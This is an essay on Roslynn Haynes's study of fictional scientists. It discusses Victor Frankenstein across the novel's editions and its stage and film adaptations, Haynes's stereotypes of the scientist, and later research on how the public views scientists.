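# Roslynn Haynes's From Faust to Strangelove and Victor Frankenstein as the mad scientist

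## Victor Frankenstein from the 1818 novel to the films

*From Faust to Strangelove* (1994) surveys how Western literature and film have portrayed the scientist. Roslynn Haynes, who was a biologist before she became a professor of English, found that the same few types of scientist recur, most of them hostile portrayals. Her argument relies most on Victor Frankenstein, who builds a living being in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. Haynes (2006), in *The Alchemist in Fiction*, calls him "the prototype of the mad scientist", obsessive, secretive and unwilling to answer for his results. Her argument therefore depends on what Victor does wrong, which readers of the novel have never agreed on.

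### The story

Walton, a polar explorer, finds Victor half dead on the Arctic ice and writes down his story. Nearly everything the reader learns therefore comes from Victor, whose story includes the Creature's own account. In the first edition, which Project Gutenberg's *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus* reproduces, Victor grows up in Geneva and at thirteen picks up a volume of Cornelius Agrippa, a Renaissance writer on magic. His father glances at the title page and calls the book "sad trash" without explaining why. Victor reads on, adds the alchemists Paracelsus and Albertus Magnus, and dreams of finding the elixir of life. At seventeen he goes to the university at Ingolstadt, where one professor laughs at his reading. Another, Waldman, wins him over by telling him that modern chemists have "acquired new and almost unlimited powers".

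Victor becomes the best student at the university. To learn what makes living things alive, he spends days and nights in vaults watching corpses decay, and he discovers how to animate dead matter, though he never tells anyone how. He then builds a body about eight feet tall because small parts slow him down. He works alone at the top of his lodgings with material from the dissecting room and the slaughterhouse, and he stops writing home. He expects a new species to bless him as its creator.

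On a November night the Creature opens an eye. Victor had chosen its features for their beauty, but he cannot bear them once they move, and he runs from the room. The Creature comes to his bedside and stretches out a hand, and Victor runs again. The next day he finds his rooms empty, claps his hands for joy, and does not look for the Creature.

Nearly two years later, someone strangles Victor's small brother William outside Geneva. Victor glimpses the Creature there in a flash of lightning and is certain it killed William, but the court tries Justine Moritz, a family servant. Victor tells everyone she is innocent but doesn't mention the Creature, because he expects people to think him mad. The court has her executed.

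The Creature tells his side on a glacier above Chamonix. He learned to speak and read by watching a family through a chink in their cottage wall, but they fled when he showed himself. He pulled a girl out of a river, and her companion shot him. He killed William on hearing the boy's surname, then planted the evidence on Justine. He asks Victor for a mate and swears that the two of them will leave for the wilds of South America. Victor agrees and sets up a laboratory on a bare island in the Orkneys, but then tears the half-made body apart. In revenge, the Creature kills Victor's friend Clerval and then, on the wedding night, his bride Elizabeth. Victor chases him north and dies on Walton's ship. Before his death, he reviews his conduct and does not find it "blameable". He tells Walton to avoid ambition, even the innocent kind that aims at scientific discovery, but then partly takes this back: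 "yet another may succeed."

Some familiar parts of the Frankenstein story are not in Shelley's novel. Victor is a student, never a doctor, and he has no lightning machine. In the creation scene, Shelley mentions only "instruments of life" and "a spark of being." The electrical machine in the book is a small one that Victor's father makes, along with a kite, to explain a thunderstorm to his teenage son. Haynes writes that Victor animates the Creature with an electrical discharge, which is a reasonable guess at what Shelley had in mind, but Shelley doesn't say so. The title of doctor was in use by 1823, when, according to Caroline Gonda in the London Review of Books, a stage burlesque had "Dr Frankenstein" in its name.

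### What did he do wrong?

On one reading, Victor sought knowledge that people ought not to have. He refuses to tell Walton how he made the Creature, and offers his own life as proof of "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge". He remembers his laboratory as a "workshop of filthy creation". The Creature comes to share this view, and plans to burn his own body so that no "curious and unhallowed wretch" can learn from it how to make another. Haynes places Victor's story in the tradition of Eden, Prometheus and Pandora's box, in which someone seeks forbidden knowledge and suffers for it.

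Victor calls a study "unlawful" if it weakens your affections and spoils your taste for simple pleasures. He applies the same test to conquest, saying that if everyone had kept to it, nobody would have enslaved Greece or destroyed the empires of Mexico and Peru. This rule is about how a man lives while he works, and it would condemn an obsessive banker as readily as an anatomist. Alice Roberts, writing as professor of public engagement in science, takes a similar view in the University of Birmingham's *The modern Prometheus* (2014). She thinks Shelley was criticising the genius who cuts himself off from other people, and that Victor would never have made the Creature if he had stopped to talk about what he was doing.

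Victor also contradicts his own warning that ambition kills. About a week before Victor dies, Walton's sailors ask their captain to turn south if the ice lets them go. Victor rouses himself and berates them for cowardice, urging them to continue the expedition: "Oh! be men, or be more than men."

The other answer is that Victor's fault lay in running away after the experiment. The Creature makes this case on the glacier, telling Victor "I ought to be thy Adam" and "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." He argues that Victor gave him life without asking and so owes him some share of happiness. Victor largely concedes this. On the glacier he feels for the first time "what the duties of a creator towards his creature were", and on his deathbed he still grants that he was bound to provide for the Creature's well-being, but says his duty to the rest of mankind was greater.

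Bruno Latour, the French philosopher of science, made this reading famous in an essay called "Love Your Monsters". He wrote that Victor's crime was that he "abandoned the creature to itself", not that he had the hubris to invent it. *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, a notice from the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank whose journal published the essay, concludes that people should raise their technologies as they would their children. The essay began as part of a long book review. Latour (2015) recalled that in the review he had compared reactions to the ecological crisis, from both left and right, with Victor's flight from the Creature, and he spoke of the "total hypocrisy" of that flight.

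In *Love Your Scapegoats*, Clive Hamilton replied that Shelley's plot would need rewriting before it could serve as a parable for ecological politics. In his version, Waldman makes the monster and glories in it, while Victor is only a nervous assistant who flees in horror. The point seems to be that the people who recoil from a technology are rarely the ones who built it.

Parts of the novel also count against Latour's reading. Villagers stone the Creature on sight and the cottagers he loves turn on him, so he would have suffered much of his misery even with a kinder maker. By the time he frames Justine, he is also choosing his cruelties with some care. The hardest case is Victor's destruction of the Creature's mate. Victor fears that she might be worse than the Creature, that she might refuse an exile she never agreed to, and that the pair might have children who would threaten the human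 species. This is the only time in the book that he thinks through the consequences before finishing the work. On the forbidden-knowledge reading he has finally learned something, but on the abandonment reading he has betrayed the Creature a second time, and three more people die as a result, including his father, who dies of grief.

Still, the 1818 text better supports the abandonment reading. Victor's discovery by itself harms nobody. The killing starts after the Creature has spent more than a year alone, and both he and Victor agree that Victor owed him something.

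### The 1831 revision

Most readers know *Frankenstein* from Shelley's 1831 revision rather than the 1818 text. Gonda notes that publishers mostly reprinted the revision until the late twentieth century. Marilyn Butler, who edited the 1818 version, argued that the revision made a daring book pious.

Butler's argument, as Haynes summarises it, starts from a quarrel between two professors at the Royal College of Surgeons in London. John Abernethy held that life needs an added force, an invisible substance resembling both the soul and electricity. William Lawrence, who was Percy Shelley's physician, held that matter alone was enough. Butler thinks that Mary Shelley took Lawrence's side, and that the Victor of 1818, fumbling to put a spark into a corpse, is a contemptuous portrait of Abernethy. In 1819 the *Quarterly Review* savaged Lawrence's published lectures, and the College suspended him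 until he agreed to withdraw them. On Butler's account, Mary Shelley feared the same treatment, so in 1831 she removed the controversial science, gave Victor speeches of remorse, and added an introduction expressing horror at any "human endeavour to mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator".

The changes support Butler's view of the tone. James (2018), in *Frankenstein 1818 and 1831*, lists 44 places where Shelley made major alterations. In the 1831 version, Victor weeps when Walton says that knowledge is worth one man's life, and asks him, "Do you share my madness?" He promises Walton an "apt moral". A guardian angel tries to turn him from his studies and fails because "Destiny was too potent", and an "Angel of Destruction" leads him to his first professor. He calls the Creature a "living monument of presumption and rash ignorance". Shelley also cut two of Victor's remarks from the scene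 with Agrippa's book. In one, he complains that teachers neglect their chances to direct pupils towards useful knowledge. In the other, he says he would probably have turned to modern chemistry if his father had given him a proper explanation. The 1818 Victor thus blames his ruin partly on too little science teaching, which suggests that he does not think science forbidden.

The religious sermon against science that some readers find in *Frankenstein* is therefore mostly in the 1831 edition. Haynes, reporting Butler, writes that the 1818 edition "carried no such moral implications", but this is too strong. The line about the danger of acquiring knowledge is already there, as are the "unlawful" studies and the filthy workshop. The first edition lacks the supernatural machinery, which weakens the charge against Victor. If Destiny had decreed his ruin, it is hard to see what he should have done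 differently. The students and staff of Marymount University who annotated Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* also observe that Victor's own hubris is to blame in 1818, while in 1831 he is at the mercy of fate or chance. Shelley claimed in her introduction that the changes were mainly of style, which the Marymount editors rightly call somewhat disingenuous.

Butler's explanation of the motive is less secure than her account of the changes, because twelve years separate Lawrence's disgrace from the new edition. Gonda's simpler explanation, which could also be true, is that the publisher, Bentley's, required revisions and a new introduction to create a new copyright, and that Shelley had wanted to rewrite parts of the book anyway.

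The 1831 revision weakens the abandonment reading in one way and strengthens it in another. An editors' note on Hypothesis from the Frankenstein Variorum, a digital comparison of the editions, describes the 1831 Creature as more monstrous and less human, and that makes his complaint easier to dismiss. But Shelley also added a passage to the opening chapter in which Victor praises his parents for their deep sense of what they owed "the being to which they had given life". Victor later gives life to a being and runs away from it, and it's difficult to believe that Shelley didn't intend the parallel.

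### On stage and on film

Richard Brinsley Peake's *Presumption; or, the Fate of Frankenstein* opened in London on 28 July 1823, three years before the 1826 play by H. M. Milner that Haynes mistakenly calls the first physical presentation of *Frankenstein*. Peake's play ran for 37 performances, as Gonda records, and three more versions had opened by early September. Shelley went to see it and enjoyed the playbill, which gave the Creature a row of dashes for a name. Peake had already judged Victor in his title, and the word "presumption" appears in one of the sentences Shelley added to the novel in 1831. She may have taken the word from Peake, but that is a guess.

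The stage plays moved the fault towards sacrilege and sorcery. Peake's title presents it as overstepping, and in John Atkinson Kerr's version of 1826 Victor has become "the Magician". The punishments are sudden and spectacular. Peake's play ends with an avalanche, in Milner's the Creature stabs his maker and jumps into Mount Etna, and in Kerr's a thunderbolt sinks them both. The Creature's side of the argument fared worse, since critics and adapters had found his eloquence implausible from the start. In Peake's parody of his own play, a theatre manager asks who taught the demon to read. Adapters who didn't believe in the Creature's speeches had little use for the complaint in them, and the abandonment reading depends on that complaint.

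These plays probably did more than the book to fix Victor in people's minds. A seat could cost a shilling, while the first edition of the novel cost sixteen shillings and sixpence. The historian William St Clair, whom Gonda quotes, reckoned that one night of any Frankenstein play brought the story to more people than the book did in ten or twenty years.

Haynes's *From Faust to Strangelove* shows how filmmakers steadily shifted blame away from Victor. In the Edison Company's *Frankenstein* of 1910, he can make the Creature only because he has let evil thoughts overcome a healthy mind. When Elizabeth's love restores him, the Creature fades into a reflection in a mirror and vanishes, leaving Victor with nothing to answer for.

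Universal's film of 1931, with Boris Karloff as the Creature, opens with a stern moral about a man of science who tried to create a man "without reckoning upon God". The plot then forgets it. A careless assistant fetches the brain of a murderer instead of a noble one, and the Creature is violent because he has the wrong part in him. As Haynes points out, this makes the disaster an experimental error, and with better precautions the next attempt might go well. She connects the forgiving plot with the adulation of scientists and inventors in the United States in the 1930s. The film ends with a wedding. (Its hero is called Henry, because Peggy Webling's play of 1930, on which Universal based the film, swapped his first name with Clerval's.)

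*Bride of Frankenstein* (1935) clears Frankenstein of the remaining blame. A second scientist, Dr Pretorius, takes over the role of wicked experimenter. He has already grown several tiny humans and wants something larger, so he forces Frankenstein to build the mate that the Creature begged for in the novel. She recoils from the Creature, who kills her, Pretorius and himself. Haynes considers Frankenstein "entirely absolved of guilt" in this film.

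In *Frankenstein 1970* (1958), Karloff plays a later Victor Frankenstein, disfigured by Nazi torture, who uses an atomic reactor to revive the being his ancestor made in 1757. The reactor blows up and radiation kills them both. The audience then sees the Creature's face for the first time, and it is Victor's own as a young man. Haynes reads the pair as the atomic scientist and atomic power. Unlike in the earlier films, the maker causes the harm directly, without an assistant or rival, and the harm has grown from a few murders to something that could reach everyone.

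The New York Review of Books counts at least ninety Frankenstein films. Modern adaptations typically humanise the Creature, according to the newsletter Strange and Wondrous, which is written by a historian of science. The newsletter describes a poster for Guillermo del Toro's 2025 version with the slogan "Only monsters play god". The slogan applies the Creature's old name, "monster", to Victor and repeats the charge that he overstepped human limits.

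## Haynes's 1994 book: the types of scientist and why they last

Haynes set out to explain what she called a "curious anomaly" in Western society. In *Haynes, Roslynn D., From Madman to Crime Fighter*, a review for the British Society for Literature and Science, Neeraja Sankaran describes the anomaly: people depend heavily on science but seem to think badly of scientists. The 1994 book's blurb summed up this opinion: "They were mad, of course. Or evil."

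In *Literature Has Shaped The Public Perception Of Science*, an article for the magazine The Scientist, Haynes cites two surveys to show that this opinion exists outside fiction. The first, Mead and Metraux's *Image of the Scientist among High-School Students* (1957), drew on essays by about 35,000 American students. Each school received one of three unfinished sentences for students to complete, about what came to mind when they thought about a scientist, what kind of scientist they would like to be (or, for girls, to marry), or what kind they would not. In response to the general sentence, the students described a brilliant, selfless man on whom the country depended. When they had to imagine being or marrying a scientist, the image was "overwhelmingly negative".

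The scientist these students rejected has little in common with Victor, and their reaction can be explained without a literary tradition going back to Faust. He bores his wife with talk she can't follow, never plays with his children, and brings home "bugs and creepy things". Some students worried about explosives that threaten all mankind or scientists selling secrets to the enemy, but mostly they found him dull and overworked. Mead and Metraux thought that students who wanted early marriage and a sociable family life would reject any career that seemed to rule these out, including a diplomat's. They blamed the image on the mass media and school materials, and noted that lessons spent watching someone pour liquids between test tubes put students off for good.

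The second survey is better evidence for Haynes's argument. In 1975 the British magazines New Scientist and New Society asked readers what they associated with scientists. The non-scientists described them fairly negatively, even when they added that the scientists they knew were different. They must have got this picture from somewhere other than experience, and fiction is an obvious candidate. However, the readers of two magazines don't represent the general public.

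Later research suggests that the anomaly is real but narrower than Haynes supposed. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* (Veldkamp, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016) found that American lay people credit scientists with more objectivity and integrity than other highly educated people. Yet *The Immoral Landscape?*, which opens with Haynes's blurb, reports that people also associate scientists with moral violations. Both findings can be true, since a person may trust a scientist to report results honestly and still suspect that he would stop at nothing to get them.

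### From Faust to Strangelove

The book has sixteen chapters. It starts with the alchemists and Dr Faustus and continues through Bacon, Newton, the eighteenth-century satirists and the Romantics. Victor has his own chapter, and the chapters after it cover the Victorians, the adventurers, a short period of scientist heroes, and the twentieth century up to the atomic age. Haynes covers German as well as English writing, and takes an inventory rather than using literary theory.

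Faust is the scholar who sells his soul to the devil for knowledge and power. The legend probably grew from a real Georg Faust, born around 1480, who was known both as a travelling conjuror and as a serious student of nature. In the German chapbook of 1587 he deserves his gruesome end, while for Goethe and other German Romantics he stands for the right to know. Haynes thinks the version that prevails at any time shows how far a society values the individual intellect over obedience. Dr Strangelove, supposedly modelled on Edward Teller, the physicist behind the hydrogen bomb, is the presidential adviser in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy about nuclear war, in which knowledge can kill everyone rather than damn only the person who seeks it, as it does in Faust's bargain.

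*From alchemy to artificial intelligence* (Haynes, 2003) lists seven stereotypes, and the table uses Haynes's names for them. Captain Nemo and *The Physicists* are examples from a review by the chemist Joyner, *From Madman to Crime Fighter* (2017). The other examples appear in Haynes's own articles.

| Type | What marks him | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evil alchemist | Pursues secret or forbidden knowledge, often fraudulently | The swindler in Chaucer's *Canon's Yeoman's Tale* |
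| Noble scientist | Serves or saves society | The rulers in Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), who suppress discoveries that might do harm |
| Foolish scientist | Is out of touch with the world, as a gullible collector or an absent-minded professor | Sir Nicholas Gimcrack in Thomas Shadwell's play *The Virtuoso* (1676) |
| Inhuman researcher | Has let his work kill his feelings | Balthazar Claës in Balzac's *La Recherche de l'Absolu* (1834), whose wife tells him science has eaten away his heart |
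| Adventurer | Crosses boundaries of space and time | Jules Verne's Captain Nemo |
| Mad, bad, dangerous scientist | Has no scruples about using power | Griffin, H. G. Wells's Invisible Man, who robs and kills to pay for his research |
| Helpless scientist | Means well but loses control of the work | Möbius in Friedrich Dürrenmatt's *The Physicists* (1961), who hides in an asylum to protect his discoveries and loses them to its director |

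Haynes (2015) points out in *Science and Literature. Are the Knowledge Wars Finally Over?* that only the noble scientist is a wholly favourable type. She regards the adventurer as a hero only with qualifications, who appears rarely and never for long.

Accounts of the 1994 list differ. Sankaran writes that the book had six types and that the 2017 edition added the mad, bad, dangerous scientist, but the 2003 article already includes him. In 2015 Haynes said the 1994 book had seven, with an "obsessive researcher" in place of the mad, bad one. Most likely the 1994 book had six and treated the madman as a kind of alchemist. *Changing children's views of science and scientists through school-based teaching* (Jane, Fleer and Gipps, 2007), which works from the 1994 text, describes the alchemist as a figure who returns at critical times as an "obsessed or maniacal scientist", though it lists only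 five types, leaving out the unfeeling researcher. Haynes later explained the seventh type as older ones, especially the alchemist, taken to "new heights of megalomania". She had evidently split one type into two by 2003 but did not update the book until 2017.

The number of types doesn't matter much, because they overlap. Broks (2018), a lecturer in science communication who admired the revised book, thinks the list could be shorter and that one character could be foolish, unfeeling and helpless at once.

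Victor fits at least five of the seven types. His reading and ambition are those of an alchemist, and Haynes calls the Creature an outsize parody of the homunculus, the tiny man that alchemists claimed to make. Like the noble scientist, he hopes to benefit others, and he neglects his family as badly as Claës does. Joyner groups him with Dr Strangelove among the dangerous scientists. Jane and colleagues list him twice, as a "lone wolf" alchemist and as a helpless scientist who lost his sense of social morality through isolation. He could also count as foolish, if Butler is right that Shelley was mocking Abernethy.

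The type a reader assigns to Victor largely determines what he is guilty of. If he is an alchemist, he was wrong to want the knowledge at all, but if he is a helpless scientist, he is as much unlucky as guilty. The 1818 text best supports the charge that he made a living being and abandoned it, and none of Haynes's types is defined by that act.

### The first reviews

Jon Turney, a historian of science at University College London, reviewed the book for Times Higher Education in *Madmen and monster-makers* (1995). He wrote that scientists had long complained about their image in fiction, but mostly based on anecdotes and prejudice. He credited Haynes with the first systematic attempt to collect the data that a scholarly answer would need. He found no really significant omissions, though he thought the grouping of the twentieth-century material was a little arbitrary.

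Turney was less impressed by the "very brief conclusion". In it, Haynes argued that the madmen and monster-makers carry a warning, and quoted Theodore Roszak, a critic of technological society, as saying that a scientist who ignores it is science's worst enemy. She also suggested that attitudes were improving, thanks to personal computers and research on global environmental problems. Turney called this "a slightly lame afterthought" and could not see the evidence for this improvement, especially since her reading in science fiction stopped with writers like Philip K. Dick and Ursula Le Guin.

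The criticism was fair, but Haynes may have been right about the trend. *British Psychological Society*, The Independent's report from the society's London conference, describes how the psychologist Helen Haste compared the image of scientists in the 1970s with that of some twenty years later. In the 1970s, people who were anxious about science expected scientists to invent something that could destroy the world. By the time of the later comparison, adolescents saw scientists as well paid, with rewarding and challenging work. Haste explained the change differently from Haynes, crediting popular science books and the growing number of scientists on television.

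The cultural historian George Rousseau raised a more basic objection in *Virtual realities* (1997), an essay on Haynes's book and two others. He wrote that an "unarticulated sense of what 'science' is" lurks behind every page. Sankaran, who quotes the line, calls the objection very valid and regrets that Haynes did not address it in the revised edition.

The objection applies most strongly to the early chapters. Marlowe's Faustus gets his powers from a devil, Chaucer's alchemist is a con man, and nobody used the word "scientist" until the 1830s. Haynes can count them all as scientists only by using a very broad definition, something like a person who seeks power through knowledge that others lack. But many characters chosen that way will be hungry for power, whatever their authors thought of science. The problem is smaller from Victor onwards. He studies chemistry at a university, and readers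 have regarded him as a scientist since the word came into use.

### Fear, power and the next discovery

In her 2003 article and *The Alchemist in Fiction* (2006), Haynes explained more fully why the stereotypes last. By then she was writing of a "master narrative", the dominant Western story about science, in which the scientist is evil, obsessive and dangerous. She thinks this narrative is fundamentally about fear.

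The fear begins with specialised knowledge, which gives a few people a kind of power that no army can win and leaves everyone else feeling ignorant and therefore powerless. In the typical story, a scientist makes a breakthrough that threatens the social order or the whole planet, through malice or by accident. Usually someone averts the disaster and the scientist suffers for what he did, often at the hands of his own creation. Audiences enjoy seeing the powerful man brought down, but they also remember how powerless they felt, and the memory adds to their older fears. When a real discovery alarms people, they draw on these fears, and journalists invoke Frankenstein.

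In 2015 Haynes extended the explanation to the foolish scientist. Writers who make the professor's experiments fail are defusing the same fear by mocking what people are afraid of. This is a neat addition because it explains two very different figures with one motive. Christopher Frayling, quoted in *Frankenstein 2.0* (Meyer, Cserer and Schmidt, 2013), has a simpler idea. He thinks stereotypes fill the gap between what specialists know and what the public understands, which they would do even if no one was afraid.

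Haynes's account explains why the mad scientist story persists even though science keeps succeeding, since each success gives people another reason to feel left behind. Its weakness is that she infers what audiences feel from the stories they are given. The students of 1957, who wrote down their own feelings, sounded bored more often than frightened.

The account also does poorly at explaining why authors write hostile portraits of scientists, since, as Turney points out, many of the most hostile came from people who knew science well. Mary Shelley followed the science of her day closely, Wells trained in biology under T. H. Huxley, and Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park*, had a medical degree. Turney also cites Brian Stableford, a technological optimist who wrote pessimistic stories about genetics because stories need drama and suspense. Stableford's reason may be enough to explain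 why writers produce mad scientists, but it doesn't explain why audiences prefer them. Turney asks why the thoroughly heroic biologist in Sinclair Lewis's *Arrowsmith* never became the standard one, when *Frankenstein* has spawned hundreds of films. The fear Haynes describes is a better answer to that question.

In 2006 Haynes gave ten reasons why the figure of the alchemist survives in modern form, and the best of them don't depend on a theory of the mind. One is that science still offers what alchemists promised: gold, youth, endless power and artificial life. Haynes matches these with lucrative industrial processes, botox and antioxidants, nuclear energy, and cloning. People want these things and distrust those who sell them, much as they did in the Middle Ages.

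Another good reason the types last is that real scientists keep supplying material. Haynes quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, as finding it "technologically sweet" (his word was "technically"). She says that Irving Langmuir of General Electric inspired the scientist in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* who plays with a lethal substance and never thinks about the consequences. Her most damning example is Enrico Fermi telling colleagues not to bother him with their scruples, because the bomb was "beautiful physics". But she takes the remark from a novel, Pearl Buck's *Command the Morning*, which is an odd source for evidence about real scientists, though her argument doesn't depend on this quotation.

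A third reason is convenience. A journalist can use the name Frankenstein to tell readers at once that an experiment is dangerous and likely to backfire, whether it involves a cloned sheep or a modified vegetable. The name could therefore stay in use long after people have stopped feeling the original fear.

Haynes also writes that *Frankenstein* came from Mary Shelley's subconscious and therefore "draws upon the collective unconscious of the race". The collective unconscious is Carl Jung's term for a store of images that he believed all humans inherit without being aware of it. Haynes's evidence is Shelley's account of a night near Geneva in 1816, after Byron had proposed that everyone in the party write a ghost story. Shelley had listened to a conversation about Erasmus Darwin, who was said to have made a piece of vermicelli move by itself. She then went to bed and saw a "pale student of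 unhallowed arts" kneeling beside the thing he had put together.

That account comes from the 1831 introduction, which Shelley wrote fifteen years after the event and, if Butler is right, with her reputation in mind. Even if Shelley dreamed exactly what she described, the dream is evidence about her. Haynes gives good personal causes for it, including the death of Shelley's first baby the year before and her silence in front of two famous poets. The parallels with older myths also have a simpler explanation. Shelley had read these stories and expected her readers to know them, since she put Prometheus in her subtitle and Milton's Adam in her epigraph.

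The historical record also fits the theory badly. In 2003 Haynes wrote that the fears behind the stereotypes "transcend time, place, and race", but her book covers only Western literature. Even there, opinion of scientists has changed a good deal. When Newton died in 1727, poets imagined him in heaven, looking for the few facts about astronomy he might have missed. A fear that all human beings inherit should not vary so much over time. Haynes's argument from power and exclusion can allow for such changes, and it does not need the collective unconscious.

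### Five traits

The tenth reason Haynes gives in 2006 is Victor's character. She names five of his traits that fit the popular image of a scientist's life, and pairs most of them with scientists' present working conditions.

The first is Victor's delusion that his research is purely for the good of humanity, when he also wants glory. Haynes remarks that scientists tend to describe the applications of their work in similar terms. The second is his secrecy, and the damage that isolation does to him. She says he works in secret because grave-robbing is illegal, and compares him with researchers who fear ethics committees or animal rights campaigners, or whose employers forbid them to publish. The legal motive is doubtful, because Victor says he avoided people "as if I had been guilty of a crime", which suggests he did not think he was committing one.

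The third trait is an obsession with finishing, and above all with finishing first. Victor gives up his family, friends and health to finish, but nobody else in the novel is trying to make a living being. The idea of a race comes from modern science, where, as Haynes says, publication and funding reward whoever finishes first.

The fourth is that he shuts out anyone who might give him ethical advice he does not want. He leaves letters from his father, Elizabeth and Clerval unanswered, and he never tells them about the experiment, so they cannot question whether it is right.

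The fifth is his refusal to take responsibility for the results. Haynes writes that Victor "cannot (or chooses not to)" restrain the Creature. If he cannot, he is her helpless scientist, but if he chooses not to, he is closer to her dangerous one. In the novel, he chooses not to at first and is unable to by the time he tries.

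## Critics, evidence and Haynes's change of view, 1995 to 2022

Haynes's 1994 book assumes that the mad scientist is common, that he stands for a criticism of science, and that he affects what people think of real scientists. She could not test these assumptions by reading fiction. Other scholars have examined all three, and none is as secure as the book makes it seem. Haynes changed her mind about the first, and since 2014 she has argued that the figure has nearly disappeared.

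### How common is he?

The best-known count is by Andrew Tudor, a British sociologist who surveyed horror films. The Independent's *The madmen who make a fiction of science* gives his results for 1,000 films released in Britain between 1931 and 1984. Mad scientists or their creations were the villains in 31 per cent of the films, and scientific research produced 39 per cent of the threats. Scientists were the heroes in only 11 per cent of the films.

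Haynes has given the period Tudor studied as both 1931 to 1960 and 1931 to 1984. The later end date is correct. Science Musings' *A vanished breed* (1989), a column about Tudor's article in Nature, also gives 1984 as the end date, though it gives 1934 as the start. It reports that the share of science-based horror fell steadily after 1960. The 31 per cent figure is therefore an average over years when mad scientists were common and later years when they were not.

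Scientific American's *Mad science synthetic polycephaly*, a post about films with two-headed monsters, describes Tudor's graph of the mad scientist's decline in horror films. In early films, evil scientists made monsters on purpose, while in later ones radiation or pollution produced them by accident. In *The Fly* (1958), a loving husband invents a machine for transporting matter, which he hopes will end famine, and doesn't notice that a fly has got in with him. From the 1960s, psychotic killers became the usual villains. Tudor recorded the mad scientist's decline five years before Haynes published her book.

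Horror is also a poor genre for judging how filmmakers treat scientists in general, since every horror film needs a threat. In *Of Power Maniacs and Unethical Geniuses*, Weingart, Weymann and Pansegrau (2003) studied a wider range of 222 films from eight decades. Weingart (2006) admits in *Chemists and their Craft in Fiction Film* that their method was rough. The team identified some 400 films about science and mostly used the ones they could get. Students did most of the coding, on a sheet with about 120 categories, and the team rarely checked whether two coders agreed. Weingart warns against applying the percentages to films in general.

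In 51 per cent of the films, science conflicted with ethical values. Only a fifth showed secret research in a private basement, the usual setting for a mad scientist. Weingart later looked separately at the films about chemistry. Discoveries were harmless in a quarter of them, dangerous by accident in more than half, and dangerous through ill will in the rest, so accidental danger was more than twice as common as deliberate harm.

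Weingart's team classed many of the scientists as "benevolent", but used the word loosely. A benevolent scientist could be naive about powerful interests, or could see other people misuse his discovery, which would make him a helpless scientist in Haynes's scheme. The "ambivalent" scientists included idealists who gradually became willing to break ethical rules for new knowledge. Haynes cites the study in support of her view, but it could also be cited as evidence that filmmakers view scientists favourably.

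Michael Crichton told an audience of American scientists that they had no cause to complain, because films portray every profession badly. Weingart thinks this is too simple, since the mad scientist is much older than Hollywood. But his collection contains only films about science, so he can't use it to test whether films portray lawyers or businessmen any better.

### Does he attack science?

Weingart, Haynes and Toumey all treat the mad scientist as a criticism of science. Toumey puts it most strongly in *The Moral Character of Mad Scientists*. He reads these stories as arguments that rational, secular science is dangerous, with the evil of science represented in the scientist's personality.

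Orthia (2011), in *Antirationalist critique or fifth column of scientism?*, uses the term "mad scientist" trope for the stereotype and this assumption combined. She acknowledges that Haynes's 1994 book found many kinds of fictional scientist, including good ones, but objects that by 2006 Haynes had made the evil scientist the master narrative. She also cites Tudor's finding that in films of the 1950s and early 1960s, scientists were mostly not to blame for the threats.

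She takes her own evidence from *Doctor Who*, the BBC series whose time-travelling hero, the Doctor, called himself a scientist for two decades. She chose three seasons from the mid-1970s, when an average of 10.5 million people watched each episode and the writers borrowed heavily from gothic horror, and she discusses eight of the seventeen serials. Many of the villains look like standard mad scientists, but the writers keep showing that they are not proper scientists. A villain may be backward, mentally ill or incompetent, and the fault lies there rather than in science.

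*The Brain of Morbius* is the Frankenstein serial. Dr Solon lives in a candlelit castle, where he has built a body from parts of others and needs only a head for it. He keeps the brain of Morbius, a fallen dictator, alive in a jar and means to restore him to power. The Sisterhood of Karn, a local order of mystics, call Solon's secret work "unnatural", much the same charge as the one that Victor sought forbidden knowledge. The Doctor, however, admires Solon's surgery and objects only to its purpose. He recalls that Solon was one of the leading neurosurgeons of his time before he left his post to join Morbius's cult.

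Solon cannot make the body function properly, which Orthia takes as a sign that his skill declined once he gave up science for politics. The Sisterhood blames supernatural forces when its sacred flame starts to die, but the Doctor looks for a physical cause and restores the flame with geochemistry and a firecracker. The mystics' beliefs also have no bearing on Solon's crime, which is serving a tyrant. A viewer who followed the dialogue would have no reason to conclude that surgeons should stop experimenting.

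In *The Robots of Death* (1977), Taren Capel, who was raised by robots and believes he is one, modifies robots to kill people. The Doctor calls him "a mad scientist, a very mad scientist", and "mad" is close to a literal description of his mental state. Harrison Chase, in *The Seeds of Doom* (1976), is a millionaire botanist who plays his own compositions to his plants and sides with a vegetable monster against all animal life. He is a "Mr" and has no doctorate.

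Similarly, in Universal's 1931 *Frankenstein*, the assistant's mistake with the brain shifts blame away from the experiment. Haynes noticed this herself, so her account of the film supports Orthia better than it supports the master narrative.

Orthia acknowledges limits to her argument. The hero of *Doctor Who* is a scientist who can explain on screen what real science is, and many mad scientist stories have no such character. The series is also more openly preachy than most fiction. Above all, she doesn't know whether viewers paid attention to the dialogue or just saw a man in a basement full of bubbling flasks and thought of science. Some viewers certainly picked up the series' enthusiasm for science. In interviews from the 1980s, several liked the idea of the Doctor as a modern knight who brings the new physics to a post-medieval world. But they were talking about the hero, and it is harder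 to tell what viewers made of the villains.

### What do audiences take from him?

Very few people have studied how films affect people's opinions of science. Weingart wrote in 2006 that "we know next to nothing" about it, and Orthia still complained of a shortage of research five years later. The studies she cites mostly show that scholars are bad at guessing how audiences interpret fiction. Viewers found political meanings in *Doctor Who* that academics had not expected, and critics who reviewed postwar British films about scientists did not always read them as later scholars have.

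Crichton argued that films have little influence, since even *Jurassic Park* reached only 8 to 15 per cent of Americans. Weingart replied that audiences' repeated return to Frankenstein matters more. But the story's popularity over two centuries doesn't show that people believe it.

There is better evidence about what people think of scientists, whatever the cause. Rutjens, Niehoff and Heine (2022), in *The (im-)moral scientist?*, tried to explain why people both trust scientists and associate them with immorality. They suspected that people's answers depend on how researchers ask the question. In December 2018 they asked 247 American adults to rate a typical citizen and either a typical scientist or a typical novelist, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some questions were general, and others were about how much the person being rated cared about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which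 psychologists call moral foundations.

| Average rating | Scientist | Novelist | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.30 | 4.96 | 4.93 |
| Competent | 6.35 | 5.96 | 5.13 |
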